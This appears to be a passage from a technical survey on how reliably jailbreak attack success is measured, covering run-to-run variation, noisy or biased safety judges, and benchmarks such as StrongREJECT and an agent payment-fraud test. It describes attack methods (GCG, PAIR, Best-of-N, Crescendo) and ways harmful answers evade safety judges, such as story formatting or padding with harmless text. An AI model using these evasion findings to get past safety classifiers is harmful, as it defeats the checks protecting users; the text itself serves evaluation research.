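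Biroli fitted both distributions to data from up to 100 altered versions of each request, on the 3B and 7B models, and compared their forecasts with a run of 10,000. Forecasts from his distribution of the share of requests still unbroken were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, and those from the Beta distribution by 1.7 on the 3B model and 1.9 on the 7B model. If an attack has broken 99% of requests, an error of that size changes the reported success rate by only about one percentage point. It matters much more for estimating how many more attempts it will take to break the last few requests.

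His account would also explain why forecasts by Hughes and colleagues and by Feng and colleagues tended to be too low. But his attack adds noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which a chatbot user can't do. A human check also found that only 14% of the answers flagged by his main judge were harmful, though the result held up with a stricter judge. Nobody has yet shown that the result holds for large commercial models, and a group of unbreakable requests would bend the curve the other way.

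The size of the test set also affects the curve. A finite test set always has a hardest request, and once the attack has usually broken all the others, the remaining failures come from that request alone. The unbroken share then falls exponentially, whatever the distribution. With 400 AdvBench requests and his main judge, Biroli saw this begin at roughly 100 attempts on the smaller Qwen model, and earlier when he used fewer requests. A sudden drop at the end of such a curve can therefore be due to the size of the test set and not to any property of the model.

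Testing more requests is often a better use of a fixed number of attempts than repeating each request more times. In simulations with 10,000 attempts in total, Feng and colleagues got the most stable estimates of α from about 1,000 requests with ten attempts each. HarmBench has only 159 requests of the kind they used, so a team restricted to it has to use the rest of its attempts on those same requests.

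## Repeating the same attack: search, judge and hardware

When a team reruns an attack with a new seed but the same code, decoding settings and attempt budget, the attack success rate may hardly change, but the attack will often break a different set of behaviours. Two experiments from 2026 measured the variation between runs. One found that most of it came from the attack's search, and the other found that most came from the judge.

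### Three runs of one search

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, studied whether putting several safeguards around the same model helps. Combining them helps most if they fail on different behaviours, so the researchers attacked seven safeguards separately and compared the lists of broken behaviours. Because a random search won't break exactly the same behaviours twice, even against the same defence, they also attacked the model three times with no safeguard to see how similar the lists from repeated attacks would be.

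The target was Vicuna 7B, an open model from 2023 with weak safety training, and the test set was the 100 behaviours in JailbreakBench. The attack was a genetic search over a population of 24 prompts, each made of sentences from a fixed pool of 30, followed by the harmful request. As in GCG, a prompt scores well if it makes the target more likely to begin its answer affirmatively. In each generation, the search keeps the best quarter of the prompts and fills the other places by recombining and randomly editing prompts. After 30 generations, a judge scores the target's answer to the final prompt.

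The attack broke about 74% of the behaviours. To compare two runs, Alotaibi and Ahmed used φ, the correlation between two lists of yes-or-no results. It is 1 if the lists are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Here is an invented example with numbers close to theirs:

| | Broken in run 2 | Not broken in run 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken in run 1 | 67 | 7 | 74 |
| Not broken in run 1 | 8 | 18 | 26 |
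| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

To get φ, multiply the two cells where the runs agree, subtract the product of the two cells where they disagree, and divide by the square root of the product of the four totals:

φ = (67 · 18 − 7 · 8) / √(74 · 26 · 75 · 25) ≈ 0.61

The three real pairs of runs had values of 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, which average 0.62. If both runs have the same success rate *p*, the share of behaviours whose label changes is

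2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − φ)

At a success rate of 74% and a φ of 0.62, about 15 of the 100 behaviours change label between two runs. If the runs had the same success rate but their results were independent, about 38 would change.

The overall success rate shows little of this because the changes largely cancel. If each of 15 changes is equally likely to go either way, the two runs' success rates will typically differ by about four percentage points. A developer who used run 1 in the example as a list of problems to fix would miss eight behaviours for which the attack succeeded only in run 2, even though the attack would look fairly repeatable from the rates alone.

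### How much of the change comes from the judge

Some of those 15 labels might change because of the judge. Alotaibi and Ahmed's judge was a language model with a scoring rubric, run at temperature zero. Across 6,474 pairs of identical calls to it, the score differed in 17.6% of pairs and the final verdict, harmful or not, differed in 4.7%.

They reduced this noise by taking the majority of five verdicts on every distinct answer. For one run, they collected enough verdicts to form two separate majorities on the same answers. The two majorities agreed with an average φ of 0.926. At a success rate of 74%, that means about three labels in 100 changed, compared with 15 when they repeated the whole attack. So most of the variation came from the search.

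The result also held up under different labels. A human annotator checked a sample that included the answers on which the judge's verdicts were split. Using the annotator's labels for those answers lowered the average φ between runs only from 0.620 to 0.594.

### Easy and hard behaviours

Two runs agree as much as they do mainly because some behaviours are much easier to break than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed fitted a model to the results for every defence, behaviour and run:

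log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = α + *u*

Here *P* is the chance that the attack succeeds, α depends on the defence and *u* depends on the behaviour. The standard deviation of *u* was 2.73, so if the attack has a 50% chance of succeeding on an average behaviour, it has a 94% chance on one that is a standard deviation easier and a 6% chance on one that is a standard deviation harder. In this model, the behaviour accounts for 69% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeds.

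This affects how a team should spend its computing time. If the 100 behaviours are a random sample from a wider set, and the team runs the attack *m* times on each of *n* behaviours, the standard deviation of the average success rate is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) · (φ + (1 − φ)/*m*) / *n*)

With the figures for Vicuna, this gives:

| Test | Standard deviation in points |
|---|---|
| 100 behaviours, one run | 4.4 |
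| 100 behaviours, three runs | 3.8 |
| 100 behaviours, unlimited runs | 3.5 |
| 300 behaviours, one run | 2.5 |

Three runs on 100 behaviours take about as much compute as one run on 300, but they reduce the uncertainty much less. Extra runs are still necessary to find out how repeatable an attack is, and are the only option if the test set has no more behaviours.

The same formula shows that the common practice of treating pooled attempts as independent gives the wrong margin of error. Alotaibi and Ahmed treat their three runs as 300 independent attempts and give a 95% interval of 69% to 79% for the success rate on the undefended model, a margin of five points. The margin should be about seven points for a claim about harmful requests in general, because the three attempts on each behaviour tend to have the same result. It should be about three points for a claim about these 100 behaviours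 only.

### When every defence gets the same seed

In an earlier version of their study, Alotaibi and Ahmed mistakenly set their seeds so that attacks on different defences used the same stream of random numbers. If neither of two defences rejects a candidate prompt or changes what the search optimizes, the search takes the same steps against both and ends with the same prompts. The results then differ only through noise in the judge's verdicts. Two filters that never block anything would seem to share a weakness because the researchers had run the same attack twice.

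Many programs use the same default seed for every condition, so this mistake is easy to make. Sharing seeds can still make a comparison of two average success rates more precise, because both defences face the same random draws. But it is misleading when the question is whether two defences fail on the same behaviours.

In the corrected version, every search has its own seed. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that at most 2% of the finished prompts were identical in any comparison between runs or defences.

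The three runs without a safeguard changed the interpretation of the main result. Two attacks on the bare model agreed at φ = 0.62. One safeguard, a classifier that screens prompts and answers, blocked nearly everything. Among the 15 pairs of the other six safeguards, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, which would look like strong evidence of shared weaknesses without the bare-model comparison. Five pairs exceeded the bare-model level, by at most 0.026, while the three estimates for the bare model were themselves spread over 0.094. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that any two of these safeguards share a weakness beyond what repeating the attack would produce.

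### Attacks that seldom succeed

Repeated runs agreed less when the attack succeeded less often. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the genetic search on Llama 2 7B Chat, which refuses far more readily than Vicuna. The search succeeded on about 15 of the 100 behaviours per run, and the average φ was 0.30. At those values, two runs would have the same success rate, but only about six of the 15 successes in one run would be repeated in the other.

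A different attack on Vicuna, in which a second language model reads the target's answers and rewrites the prompt, gave a similar φ, again 0.30. It succeeded 22% of the time. It tried only 24 candidate prompts per behaviour, compared with 720 for the genetic search, so luck may have mattered more. Behaviour difficulty also explained less of the variance for this attack (39%) and for the genetic search on Llama 2 (50%), so the 69% figure is specific to one attack on one weakly aligned model.

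Estimates of φ are noisy when few behaviours break. On Llama 2, the three pairs of runs gave 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171. After two runs, Alotaibi and Ahmed had only the first figure, and no pair of safeguards exceeded it, which would have confirmed the Vicuna result. The third run lowered the average to 0.30, and eight pairs of safeguards exceeded that. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that one pair of runs isn't enough to measure how repeatable an attack is.

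### Why greedy answers change

Hardware and software were a smaller source of variation. Alotaibi and Ahmed used greedy decoding, but when they sent 700 attack prompts through the same defences again, 6.3% of the answers changed. Where answers changed, the old and new versions matched for a median of 448 characters, then continued in different but coherent ways.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

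A language model scores each possible next token by computing very long sums, which a graphics processor splits into pieces and adds separately. Software often runs prompts in batches, and the size and make-up of a batch can change how the processor splits the sums. The same prompt may therefore get slightly different scores in different batches, even though no step is random.

These differences usually have no effect because the best token scores well above the others. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can decide which one greedy decoding picks. Every later token depends on that choice, so the rest of the answer can be completely different. Running the same prompts in the same batches should avoid the problem. The study's simple attacks, which involve no search, did give identical results in all three runs.

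The size of the effect varies a lot. About 94% of the answers stayed the same here, far more than the AdversariaLLM team found with standard code for grouped prompts on Llama 3.1 8B. On a hosted service, the provider, not the customer, normally decides how to group prompts. This may be one reason Monteuuis and colleagues got changing answers from Claude models at temperature zero. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

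A change in a response's wording often leaves the verdict the same. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports how often a single run on Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, gave the same verdict as five runs with different seeds combined. The agreement was 98.7% at temperature zero, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1.0. These figures are inflated because the single run is one of the five. One of five coin tosses would agree with the majority 69% of the time by chance. Still, the pattern suggests that ordinary sampling changes far more verdicts than rounding does.

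### Four attacks and a judge with a temperature

Monteuuis and colleagues studied Best-of-N and three other attacks that get feedback from a judge while they search. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the prompt after reading the target's last answer. TAP does this along several branches at once and drops the least promising ones. Crescendo starts with a harmless conversation and moves towards the harmful request over several turns.

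Each attack ran with five seeds. The targets were five open models with fairly limited safety training: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Gemma 3 1B, and a small Granite model from IBM. The judges were two sizes of the Llama Guard 3 classifier. A separate final evaluation then tested the prompt each search had found. The table shows how much each setting changed the attack success rate.

| Setting | Effect in percentage points |
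|---|---|
| Seed of the attack | up to 20, in either direction |
| Target's temperature in the final test | up to 18, in either direction |
| Target's temperature during the search | up to 18 on the 70B model, little on the others |
| Judge's temperature during the search | up to 30 for Best-of-N with the larger judge, little for the other attacks |
| Judge's temperature in the final test | up to 54 |
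| Several harmful verdicts in a row instead of one | 12 to 24 lower |

The seed and the target's temperature in the final test did not change which attacks ranked higher. This supports comparing attacks within one study, but a shift of a few points could easily reverse the order of two attacks with nearly equal success rates.

The last row of the table is the basis for their proposed metric, Consistency for Attack Success. It counts a prompt as successful only if *k* checks in a row come back harmful, with *k* up to ten. This is the opposite of many-trial scoring. If each check succeeds independently with probability *p*, all ten succeed with probability *p*¹⁰, so a prompt that works 80% of the time would pass all ten checks only about 11% of the time.

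The results of Monteuuis and colleagues suggest that this mostly tests the judge, although they present it as a test of whether a jailbreak prompt works dependably. The judge appears to have scored the same answer ten times. When they set its temperature to zero, requiring ten harmful verdicts gave the same success rate as requiring one. If the target model had written a new answer for each check, some prompts would have failed at least one of the ten, even with a perfectly consistent judge. Their list of settings also defines the checks as repeated evaluations by the judge.

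According to the paper's abstract, success rates fall by up to 30 points when a *prompt* has to work more than once, but according to the results section, repeated verdicts lower them by 12 to 24 points. Better evidence about prompts comes from Hughes and colleagues, whose successful Best-of-N prompts usually failed when reused.

### How a small amount of judge noise becomes a large effect

A worked example shows why the judge's temperature matters so much in this test. Suppose that, at temperature 1, a judge labels a certain answer harmful with probability *q*. Lowering the temperature to θ changes the probability to

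*q*^(1/θ) / (*q*^(1/θ) + (1 − *q*)^(1/θ))

At temperature zero, the judge always gives the more likely label. The chance of ten harmful verdicts in a row is then:

| Chance of a harmful verdict at temperature 1 | Ten in a row at temperature 0 | Ten in a row at temperature 0.5 | Ten in a row at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100% | 99.9% | 90% |
| 90% | 100% | 88% | 35% |
| 60% | 100% | 2.5% | 0.6% |

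With a single verdict, raising the judge's temperature could raise or lower the success rate, because the judge would also label some probably harmless answers as harmful. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row rules out nearly all of those answers, so a higher temperature can lower the rate a lot but can't raise it much.

The search makes borderline answers more common. Best-of-N makes many attempts and stops as soon as the judge labels an answer harmful. If the judge's verdicts vary randomly, some searches will end on an answer the judge flagged by luck, and a second verdict on that answer will often differ. Monteuuis and colleagues recovered up to 30 points by requiring several harmful verdicts before the search stopped.

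Setting the judge's temperature to zero removes most of this noise but doesn't make the verdicts more accurate, since a borderline answer can get the same wrong label every time.

The effect of the seed is harder to interpret because the paper is inconsistent about the size of its test set. The intervals in its appendix are based on 1,000 prompts, but JailbreakBench, which it cites, has only 100 harmful requests. With 100 prompts, a 20-point gap would not be very surprising as the largest of many comparisons, but with 1,000 it would be extremely unlikely unless one seed happened to help the attack on many prompts at once.

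The intervals are probably too narrow in either case, because the appendix treats 1,000 prompts with five seeds each as 5,000 independent results. If runs agreed as closely as they did on Vicuna, those results would carry about as much information about harmful requests in general as 1,400 independent ones, and the intervals should be almost twice as wide.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Alotaibi and Ahmed kept the judge's noise low by setting its temperature to zero, taking the majority of five verdicts, and giving identical answers the same label. Monteuuis and colleagues deliberately raised the judge's temperature and then required a series of harmful verdicts, which magnifies any inconsistency. It is therefore unsurprising that they found a larger effect from the judge.

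The attacks also used the judge differently. The genetic search chose prompts by the probability of an affirmative opening, and the judge evaluated only the result. In the experiment by Monteuuis and colleagues, a random verdict from the judge could end a search early and determine which prompt went into the final test.

The studies also measured different things. Monteuuis and colleagues measured the overall success rate, where changes in opposite directions cancel out. On Vicuna, a new seed changed the label of about 15 behaviours in 100 but would typically move the rate by only about four points, so most of the variation that Alotaibi and Ahmed found would not show up in a comparison of rates.

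Neither result therefore gives a general ranking of the sources of variation. With a judge at temperature zero and an attack that produces one final prompt, the search is likely to matter more than the judge. If a judge with random outputs decides when the search stops, the judge can easily matter more than the seed. To find out which case applies with little compute, a team can judge one set of saved answers twice before running a second attack.

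### Agents that can send money

Both experiments used small or weakly aligned models and attacks that ask for harmful text. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models acting as personal assistants with access to simulated payment, messaging and other apps. GPT-5.4 plays an attacker who pretends to be someone such as a relative and tries to talk the assistant into transferring money or revealing a password. The attack succeeds if the software's log records the transfer or disclosure, so no judge is needed and judge noise can't affect the success rate.

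They repeated part of the benchmark three times on three models. In the "Social" tasks they chose, the agent could check the attacker's story. In the "Agent Expense" tasks, where the agent has its own spending allowance, accomplices confirmed the lies. The last column of the table shows the number of successful attacks in each run, reconstructed from the published means and standard deviations.

| Model | Tasks | Mean success rate | Standard deviation in points | Successes that fit |
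|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Social | 13.3% | 5.8 | 1, 1 and 2 of 10 |
| GLM-5 | Social | 13.3% | 5.8 | 1, 1 and 2 of 10 |
| Qwen3 8B | Social | 53.3% | 11.5 | 4, 6 and 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | Agent Expense | 33.3% | 0.0 | 2, 2 and 2 of 6 |
| GLM-5 | Agent Expense | 11.1% | 9.6 | 0, 1 and 1 of 6 |
| Qwen3 8B | Agent Expense | 38.9% | 9.6 | 2, 2 and 3 of 6 |

He et al. don't state how many tasks each figure is based on. The benchmark's design implies ten, with five scenarios in each of two languages. Ten tasks fit the Social results but can't produce a rate of 33.3% in all three runs. The Agent Expense results fit six tasks, which leaves four unaccounted for.

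With so few tasks, one changed result moves the success rate by 10 or 17 points. The standard deviations of up to 11.5 points come from runs that differ by one or two successful attacks. GPT-5.4's standard deviation of zero is weak evidence of stability, because two successes out of six could easily recur by chance, and not necessarily on the same two tasks.

He and colleagues attribute all of the variation to the attacker's changing dialogue, but the agent is also a language model, so its answers may vary too. They reasonably argue that their full results are stable because they cover many more tasks. If the repeated tasks are typical, a model's success rate on the 160 Chinese tasks would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. That is small compared with the gap between GPT-5.4 at 18.1% and Qwen3 8B at 84.3%. But it is too large to rank GPT-5.4 against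 GPT-6, which had the lowest rate of the unmodified models at 16.9%, because they differ by only two tasks out of 160.

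## How the choice of judge changes the result

He et al. could tell from a log of payments and messages whether an attack succeeded. Most red-teaming tests instead measure whether a model produces harmful text, and with no such log to check, a judge has to read each answer and decide. The judge can be wrong even if it gives the same verdict every time it reads the same answer.

### Four kinds of judge

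Red-teaming studies use four kinds of judge. The cheapest is string matching, which searches responses for refusal phrases. The others are fine-tuned classifiers (such as the HarmBench classifier or Meta's Llama Guard), general models prompted with grading instructions (such as GPT-4o), and people. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 39 used classifiers, 35 used prompted models, 14 used string matching and 13 used people, with some papers using more than one kind.

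*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared the HarmBench classifier with three small prompted models on 596 answers, each labelled by three people. The last column is calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Judge | Share of harmful answers caught | Share of flagged answers that were harmful | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 53% |
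| Phi-3.5 mini | 65% | 81% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17% | 94% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6% | 89% | 3% |

The success rate for the same answers ranges from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. Larger models would probably do better as judges, and Gao did not tune the instructions. The HarmBench classifier also had an advantage, because its developers built this test set to validate it.

Judges can agree on most answers and still disagree about most of the successes. In the test by Wan and colleagues, all eight judges rejected 918 of the 1,040 answers and accepted ten. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that a human annotator counted as successes. The measured success rate also depends on the cutoff. With one judge that scored harm from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% when a score of 3 was enough and 1.3% when only a 5 counted.

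### From not refusing to being useful

In 2023, a team reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded 43% of the time against GPT-4. When Souly, Lu and colleagues tried to reproduce this in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), GPT-4 did not refuse, but its answers were mostly too empty or incoherent to help an attacker.

Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 requests with answers that a person can check, and a stricter judge. A language model decides whether the target refused, then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

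score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores zero, and so does a willing answer with the lowest rating on both scales. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625. Later studies often count anything above 0.5 as a success. Souly and colleagues also trained a small classifier to predict these scores, so researchers can run the judge on their own machines.

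They compared both versions with earlier judges on 1,361 answers, using the median rating from five people as the correct score. The second column below shows each judge's average error on a scale from 0 to 1. The third shows the correlation between its ranking of jailbreaks and the human ranking on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Judge | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| String matching | +0.48 | −0.39 |
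| GPT-4 with a harm scale | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, prompted | +0.01 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, small classifier | −0.02 | 0.90 |

String matching exaggerated success and also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order. Souly and colleagues traced this to jailbreaks making answers worse, which a search for refusal phrases doesn't detect. They ran 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model without safety training, so there were no refusals to overcome. The jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. These jailbreaks also lowered GPT-4o's scores on ordinary exam questions.

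A judge's average error can be near zero even when its individual scores are wrong, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. On answers that people rated at least partly harmful, the HarmBench classifier was typically off by 0.24 and the prompted StrongREJECT judge by 0.20.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested eight attacks on 50 requests to each of three open models. Translation into languages with little training data had the highest success rate of the eight under string matching (96.0%) and the lowest under a judge using StrongREJECT's criteria (2.7%). Of 50 Vicuna answers that the researchers read, 31 were just the request translated back into English.

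The StrongREJECT-style judge was not always the strictest. An attack that reworded requests persuasively had a success rate of 52.7% under this judge and 6.7% under an older fine-tuned classifier. These differences may come partly from how each procedure chose among several answers to the same request.

A stricter definition doesn't suit every purpose. Wan and colleagues distinguish between complying with a request and giving an answer that could cause harm. A developer checking whether safety training held may care about a willing but useless answer, since a more capable model might have given a useful one. The same answer should count for little in an estimate of present danger.

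### Unequal errors on two models

A judge's mistakes matter most in comparisons when they are more common on one model than another. The formula from Chouldechova and colleagues, TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), gives the measured rate from the true rate α and the judge's true and false positive rates. Suppose two models both have a true success rate of 20%, and the judge catches 90% of real successes on each. It wrongly flags 5% of failures on the first model and 15% on the second:

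- First model: 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 22%
- Second model: 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.80 = 30%

The second model looks eight points less safe. False flags matter even more when attacks rarely succeed. If the true attack success rate were 1% on both models, the measured rates would be about 6% and 16%, almost entirely because of the judge's errors.

The same judge can perform better on one model's answers than on another's. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, compared Llama Guard's verdicts with human ones. They agreed on 93% of answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 79% of those from Qwen3 8B. Corrected for chance agreement, the scores were 0.83 and 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement, though such corrections can exaggerate differences when nearly all answers have the same label.

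Two judges can rank a pair of models in opposite orders if their error rates differ between the models. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, the human annotator found that GCG succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 7B Chat and 5.0% of requests to Llama 3 8B Instruct, which is no clear difference. Llama 3 looked safer under the HarmBench classifier, which gave 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, but less safe under OpenAI's moderation tool, which gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The classifier had missed many of Llama 3's fake news stories and reviews, while the moderation tool had flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons.

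A very large difference between attacks can remain when the judge changes. Wan and colleagues also tested an attack that removes the pattern of internal activity associated with refusal. Its success rate was 58 to 91 points higher than GCG's, depending on which of the eight judges scored it.

In the largest comparison of two judges, Beyer and colleagues ran ten attacks against 25 models on 300 HarmBench requests and scored all 5,269,564 answers with both the HarmBench classifier and StrongREJECT's small classifier. StrongREJECT gave lower success rates, as its stricter definition would suggest. The gap between the judges reached 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models, and because it varied, the choice of judge can change the rankings. The gap differed clearly even among four models built from Mistral 7B.

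Their comparison had no human labels, so it can't show which judge was more accurate. Scoring each request over many trials may have widened the gaps between judges, since one disputed answer among hundreds could change the result for a request.

If the error rates are known, researchers can solve the formula for the true rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a 2025 paper on this correction, estimates the judge's error rates from a set of human-labelled answers. In the example above, the correction recovers 20% for both models, but only if the error rates are estimated separately for each. Applying the first model's rates to the second gives 29%, which widens the gap from eight points to nine.

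Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more serious problem when judges marked exam answers. Correcting two models' scores with the judge's error rates on only one of them ranked the models in the wrong order with high confidence. The correction is also unreliable when TPR and FPR are close together, because it divides by the difference between them, and a small divisor magnifies any error in the estimates.

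### A coin flip on the hard answers

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked on the 5.27-million-answer comparison, later collected human labels for *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They tested 100 HarmBench requests on four open models (Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B), using repeated plain requests, GCG, PAIR, Best-of-N and a version of GCG guided by a judge's scores. People rated 6,642 of the answers from 1 to 5, and ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful.

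The researchers tested four judges on a balanced subset of 2,746 answers, where guessing would be right half the time. The paper reports an average accuracy of 57% in one part and 53% in another. Accuracy varied with the attack and the target model. On answers to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 27B. Changing the cutoff would not have helped much. JailJudge, another of the four, had a 48% to 64% chance of scoring a random harmful answer above a random harmless one, depending on the attack used on Llama 3.1 8B.

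These figures apply to unusually hard answers. To save money, people labelled only answers that StrongREJECT's small classifier had flagged, which removed nearly all the plain refusals. Suppose a judge handles 900 clear refusals correctly and gets 55 of 100 difficult answers right. Its overall accuracy is 95.5%, though it does little better than chance on the difficult answers. High accuracy in earlier tests is therefore compatible with these results, but whether an attack counts as a success often depends on the difficult answers.

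Of the 6,642 answers that StrongREJECT's classifier had flagged, people rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful, according to the paper's counts. (The percentages printed beside the counts are reversed, but the paper also says that answers became rarer as the harm rating rose, which supports the counts.) This looks inconsistent with the classifier's near-zero average error in 2024, but the difference probably comes from selection. These attacks can produce thousands of answers per request, and the researchers kept only the flagged ones, which concentrates the classifier's mistakes.

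### False positives and Best-of-N

Best-of-N gives a judge the most opportunities to flag a harmless answer as harmful. It had the highest reported success rate of the attacks on Gemma 3 1B, but the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful.

This correction estimates how often a single flagged answer is a real success, so it can underestimate success on a request with several flagged answers. If the judge's precision is 25% and its errors are independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one of ten flagged answers is harmful. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

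False positives don't explain all of Best-of-N's success. Hughes and colleagues checked every flagged answer by hand and still found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 78% of requests. The correction on Gemma 3 1B shows that Best-of-N results are unreliable without such checks, but it doesn't show that the attack fails.

If a judge's errors were independent, a 1% false positive rate would lead it to wrongly mark about 63% of requests as successful attacks after 100 attempts at each, even if the model never complied. Real errors tend to cluster, because answers to the same request often share the wording or ambiguity that misled the judge. Suppose that for one request in ten, a judge wrongly flags 10% of answers, and that it makes no mistakes on the other requests. Its average false positive rate is still 1%, but after 100 attempts it would wrongly mark only about 10% of requests.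 Researchers can't tell which case applies from the average alone, so a judge for many-trial attacks needs to be tested on many answers per request.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* sent each of 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times. String matching counted at least one success for every request, while the StrongREJECT-style judge did so for half of them. The answers included incoherent and unrelated text.

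### Two datasets for testing judges

ReliableBench, one of two datasets proposed by Schwinn and colleagues, keeps the 41 behaviours, out of 100, on which judges were most accurate. This raises the judges' average accuracy to 70%. Accuracy on new answers would probably be somewhat lower, because the researchers used the same data to choose the behaviours and to measure accuracy. Keeping only easy-to-judge behaviours may also leave out important risks, such as subtle propaganda, which may be harder to recognise than explicit violence.

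JudgeStressTest contains 971 answers on which at most one of the four judges was right, so developers can use it to look for weaknesses in a new judge. When the other three judges were all wrong, the reported accuracy of the remaining judge fell to between 17% and 30%. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, it would have stayed near its usual level of just over 50%. Because judges make many of the same mistakes, adding more judges to a vote doesn't reliably correct the verdict.

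### The same harmful content as a story

An answer's style can affect a judge's verdict even when its content stays the same. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers as bullet points, news reports and stories. When people checked the rewritten answers, their labels matched the original ones at least 99% of the time. Four judges scored the rewritten answers at temperature zero.

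| Judge | Harmful answers missed, original style | Harmful answers missed, story style |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 12 more of the 50 harmful answers when they were written as stories. Llama Guard missed one fewer, but wrongly flagged three more harmless ones. The HarmBench classifier counted 51% of the same 100 answers as successful attacks when they were written as bullet points, and 39% when they were written as stories. It could therefore make a role-play attack, which tends to produce stories, look weaker than an attack that produces lists, even if both obtain the same information.

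Eiras and colleagues also added harmless text before and after each answer. WildGuard, the most accurate of the four judges on the original answers, then missed all 50 harmful ones.

### Automatic scanners

Companies can also test models with vulnerability scanners, programs that send many attack prompts and report how often each type of attack succeeds. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) examined Garak, a popular open-source scanner. Most of its built-in judges look for fixed phrases or patterns. The researchers ran 25 types of attack on Mistral Small, Command A and GPT-5 mini, then scored the same answers with both Garak's judges and Grok 4.1.

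The two sets of verdicts differed on more than 5% of answers for 22 of the 25 types, and on more than half for six. The 22 of 25 count alone doesn't show how wrong the scanner's results are, because the 5% threshold is low and disagreements in opposite directions can cancel out in the success rate. The extreme cases are more informative, such as the "Misleading" category, where the judges disagreed on 97% of answers.

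Erez and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as a reference to decide which judge was right. On the 22 types, Garak's judges agreed with it 72% of the time, and Grok did 89% of the time. Grok may have scored higher partly because it and the reference are both language models and could make the same mistakes. But GPT-5.2 agreed with a human annotator on 93% of 200 answers, so shared mistakes probably don't explain the whole gap.

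Garak's own judges did better than Grok on four types of attack, so replacing them all with Grok isn't the best solution. Replacing only the few worst raised accuracy to 82% and added 15 cents to the cost of a scan, compared with $5.25 for replacing them all.

The paper warns that success rates can vary by up to 33 points in either direction, which is a worst case. Its appendix calculates this range from the share of answers on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed, as if every disagreement moved the rate the same way.

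### Better judges and human checks

Beyer and colleagues acknowledge the counterargument that judges are improving and that no other method is practical for so many answers. The evidence for improvement is good. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judges on two human-labelled sets of 400 and 330 answers. The best, JADES, splits a request into smaller questions and scores each part of the answer separately. It was right 92.3% and 95.2% of the time on the two sets, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. StrongREJECT came second, at 89.5% and 93.0%.

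JADES may have had an advantage on the first set, which comes from the same paper, but it also won on the second. Its error rate is low enough for many single-trial comparisons but too high for results from many trials that nobody checks. Even with a 3.9% false positive rate, 100 independent attempts would produce at least one false positive 98% of the time. The false positive rate would be lower on plain refusals, which the second set left out.

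Human annotators also disagree, so some apparent mistakes may be reasonable differences of opinion. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), one annotator marked 161 of 1,050 request-and-answer pairs as harmful and another marked 103, which gives success rates of 15% and 10% for the same answers. The language model judge marked 163 and agreed with the first annotator more often than the second annotator did.

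Annotators can agree much more closely than that. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two annotators agreed on 182 of 183 clear verdicts about whether an answer was unsafe. Their written rubric may have helped, and the answers they judged may also have been easier. Human disagreement limits how precisely anyone can measure harm, but a judge that flags refusals because they mention bombs is still making an error.

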